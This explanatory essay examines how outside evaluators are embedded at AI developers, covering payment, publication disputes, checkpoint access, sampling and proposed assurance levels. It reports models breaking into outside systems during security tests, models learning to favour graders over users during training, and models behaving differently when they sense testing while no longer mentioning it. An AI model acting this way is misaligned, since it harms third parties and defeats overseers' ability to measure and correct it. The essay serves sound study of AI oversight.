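The companies are also cautious because an evaluator who has seen one developer's training methods could take them to a competitor. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Either measure would probably protect secrets, but an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager to an evaluator while a colleague listens. A small organisation that can work for only one developer at a time also has more to lose if that developer ends the relationship.

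### Who pays, and what evaluators fear losing

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought embedded evaluation requires in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter dated September 18. It has five conditions:

- Evaluators have full editorial control, no significant other business with AI developers and no payment that depends on what they find.
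- Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only a few interests, such as security and intellectual property.
- Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
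- Evaluators have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Direct payment does not break the first condition unless the payment depends on the findings. But a consulting firm that helps clients use AI may have other reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

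METR was discussing work at Anthropic that METR would fund itself. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace. This avoids the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had. Some critics still question METR's independence because it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives.

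Even unpaid evaluators have something to lose, because they need the developer's permission to do their work. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI and edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They say that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stand by their findings. But they acknowledge that some of their decisions about what to write and redact reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

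That worry is reasonable, since a company annoyed by a voluntary investigation may not allow another. It also means that readers cannot tell how much milder the report is than one by an investigator with a legal right of entry. A shared fund like Gujarat's would not solve this problem on its own, because developers could still refuse to let evaluators in.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

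Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

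Anthropic's distinction gives a new evaluator a reason to be lenient with the company at first. Suppose a firm expects to write one report under supervision and five without it. If the firm believes a harsh first report could lose it the other five, it may save its criticism for later, and by then it might be used to being lenient.

OpenAI's terms allow assessors to reach their own conclusions but restrict the evidence they can publish. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

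This rule is fair in one respect, since an employee may misremember or know only part of the story. But if an employee tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, and no document records the conversation, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, which might embarrass the company, but they could not judge whether the matter was serious.

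Transluce's agreement has a wider gap because Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish any results about such models. Yet the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during security tests, not while customers were using them. If Transluce found that an internal model tended to do the same, it could say so in its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it could not tell Hugging Face or anyone else outside the company who might be harmed.

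The committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions. It could be an effective reader because it can question executives without exposing trade secrets. But the public would have to trust the committee to act on what it learned.

### What a test of the finished model misses

Before embedded evaluation, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release, though they sometimes got more than the finished product. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, as well as the versions it was considering for launch. An assessor who receives only the final checkpoint can see how the model behaves but not how that behavior developed.

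Testing earlier copies of a model can show how its behaviour changed during training. In previous work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to prefer over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses. An assessor who tested ten checkpoints might find that this change began when the developer introduced a particular set of training tasks. The developer could then fix those tasks, whereas a single test at the end would only have shown that a problem existed.

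Signs that a model is adjusting its behaviour to its audience may also disappear. Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce found that leading models behaved slightly differently depending on whom they thought they were talking to, and tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did.

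Suppose 30% of a model's written reasoning mentions being in a test at an early checkpoint, and only 2% does at the end. The model may recognise fewer tests by then, or it may still recognise them but mention them less often. An assessor with all the checkpoints could compare how the model behaves on tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. If that difference in behaviour stayed the same while the mentions fell, the model would more likely still be recognising tests without saying so. An assessor with only the final model could not see the decline and might be reassured by the 2% figure.

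Evaluation awareness does not always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about how they would be graded, yet respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they gave inaccurate estimates of how often each one misbehaved.

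A finished model can also change after the test. The developer may connect it to a web search or let customers retrain it, and outside researchers may find ways to improve its performance. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing again after changes like these and whenever a model in training outperforms the previous best one.

### Sampling inside a developer

Embedded evaluators also have to sample. For its first assessment, METR will use checkpoints, monitoring records and transcripts from one training run. It will learn nothing about OpenAI's other runs, however many of those transcripts it reads. Starting with the largest run is sensible, but the Hugging Face break-in came from tests that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover.

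A random sample also has to come from a complete set of records. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their investigation in August, but ended up spending six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Nobody has shown that OpenAI withheld the missing transcripts on purpose. But if the researchers had accepted the first set, even a random sample of it could have misled them.

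The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged significantly less reliable than people. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Using agents raises the review rate but may lower the recognition rate. The probability of detection depends on both, so an assessor who reports only the number of transcripts covered leaves out the recognition rate.

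Chiodo argues that auditors also need to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reading random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, and assessors could use both tests and samples of real use, since they provide different information.

### Four levels of assurance

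Two audits can both be independent and still justify very different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for "frontier" AI, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the best.

At AAL-1, described as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

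Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. OpenAI's pilots are difficult to assign to a level. Assessors can examine unreleased models and training records, which goes beyond testing a public product. But each pilot covers a narrow subject, and OpenAI chooses many of the models, documents and employees that assessors see. Even together, the four assessments do not cover the whole company if nobody examines matters that fall between their subjects, such as who can stop a test after an alert.

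The proposal would also have auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when one of them no longer held. For example, if an auditor found in March that a filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the developer replaced the model in April, the developer could no longer cite the 99% figure in May. Auditors would periodically inspect things that change slowly, such as management, use software to monitor fast-changing things continuously, and carry out extra reviews after a release or a serious incident.

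Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body to audit the auditors, which they compare to the PCAOB. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also repeat a random share of each auditor's work, as in Gujarat, but developers would then have to give a second group of outsiders access.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. That is no reason to dismiss the scheme, since it would expose weak audits, including any by these organizations. But the levels are still only a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether investors or customers would care about the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

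### Box-ticking and false comfort

Critics of audits worry that companies will learn to pass them without becoming safer. The multitasking problem is one reason to expect this, since auditors can verify more easily that a safety document exists than that anyone acted on it. Brundage and colleagues themselves list the risk of frontier audits becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges. They propose letting auditors set their own criteria and change the scope when they find something unexpected, rather than confirm measures the company has chosen.

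Two auditors who use different criteria may reach different verdicts on the same company, and a developer could then look for the more lenient auditor. Standard terms would make this harder, and so would having someone other than the developer choose the auditor.

An audit can also mislead people who read only the headline. A customer who hears that four independent organisations are assessing OpenAI may assume that they are checking everything. Apollo and Transluce can partly guard against this by publishing the limits on their work. Transluce also plans to list the access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This should help careful readers, but probably not those who read only the headline.

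False comfort could affect the developer as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, and Anthropic says evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility. Still, a manager under pressure may find it easier to cut an internal test when outsiders will examine the model anyway. Suppose the developer's own staff catch 60% of dangerous faults, and outsiders catch 20% of those that remain. Together they catch 68%. If the developer relaxes and its staff catch only 50%, the total falls to 60%, the same as before the outsiders were involved.

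Nobody has determined whether AI companies relax in this way. Assessors could help find out by recording how much internal testing a developer did before the assessment and whether it did less afterwards.

### What outside scrutiny has changed so far

Outside scrutiny has already improved what some AI companies know or disclose, and it has affected public debate. Anthropic found the January break-in while gathering material for METR, after its own search had missed it. OpenAI supplied more complete transcripts after METR and Redwood pointed out the gaps. According to NPR, a November report by METR on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development led some people to call for new regulation. None of these cases shows that a company took fewer risks because it expected a check.

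The larger benefits of outside audits are still predictions. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to improve safety and make investors more confident, and OpenAI expects its assessors to uncover failures it had not anticipated. By the end of November 2026, those assessors had only just begun work or were about to begin. Any later improvement will be hard to attribute to them because much else changed at the same time. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI also described the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and the choice of assessors, but he noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge and suspects the company is retreating from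 it.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access. If both reports list the requests that OpenAI refused, readers can compare the lists. A shorter list the second time could mean that OpenAI had become more open, or that Transluce had avoided requests it expected OpenAI to refuse.
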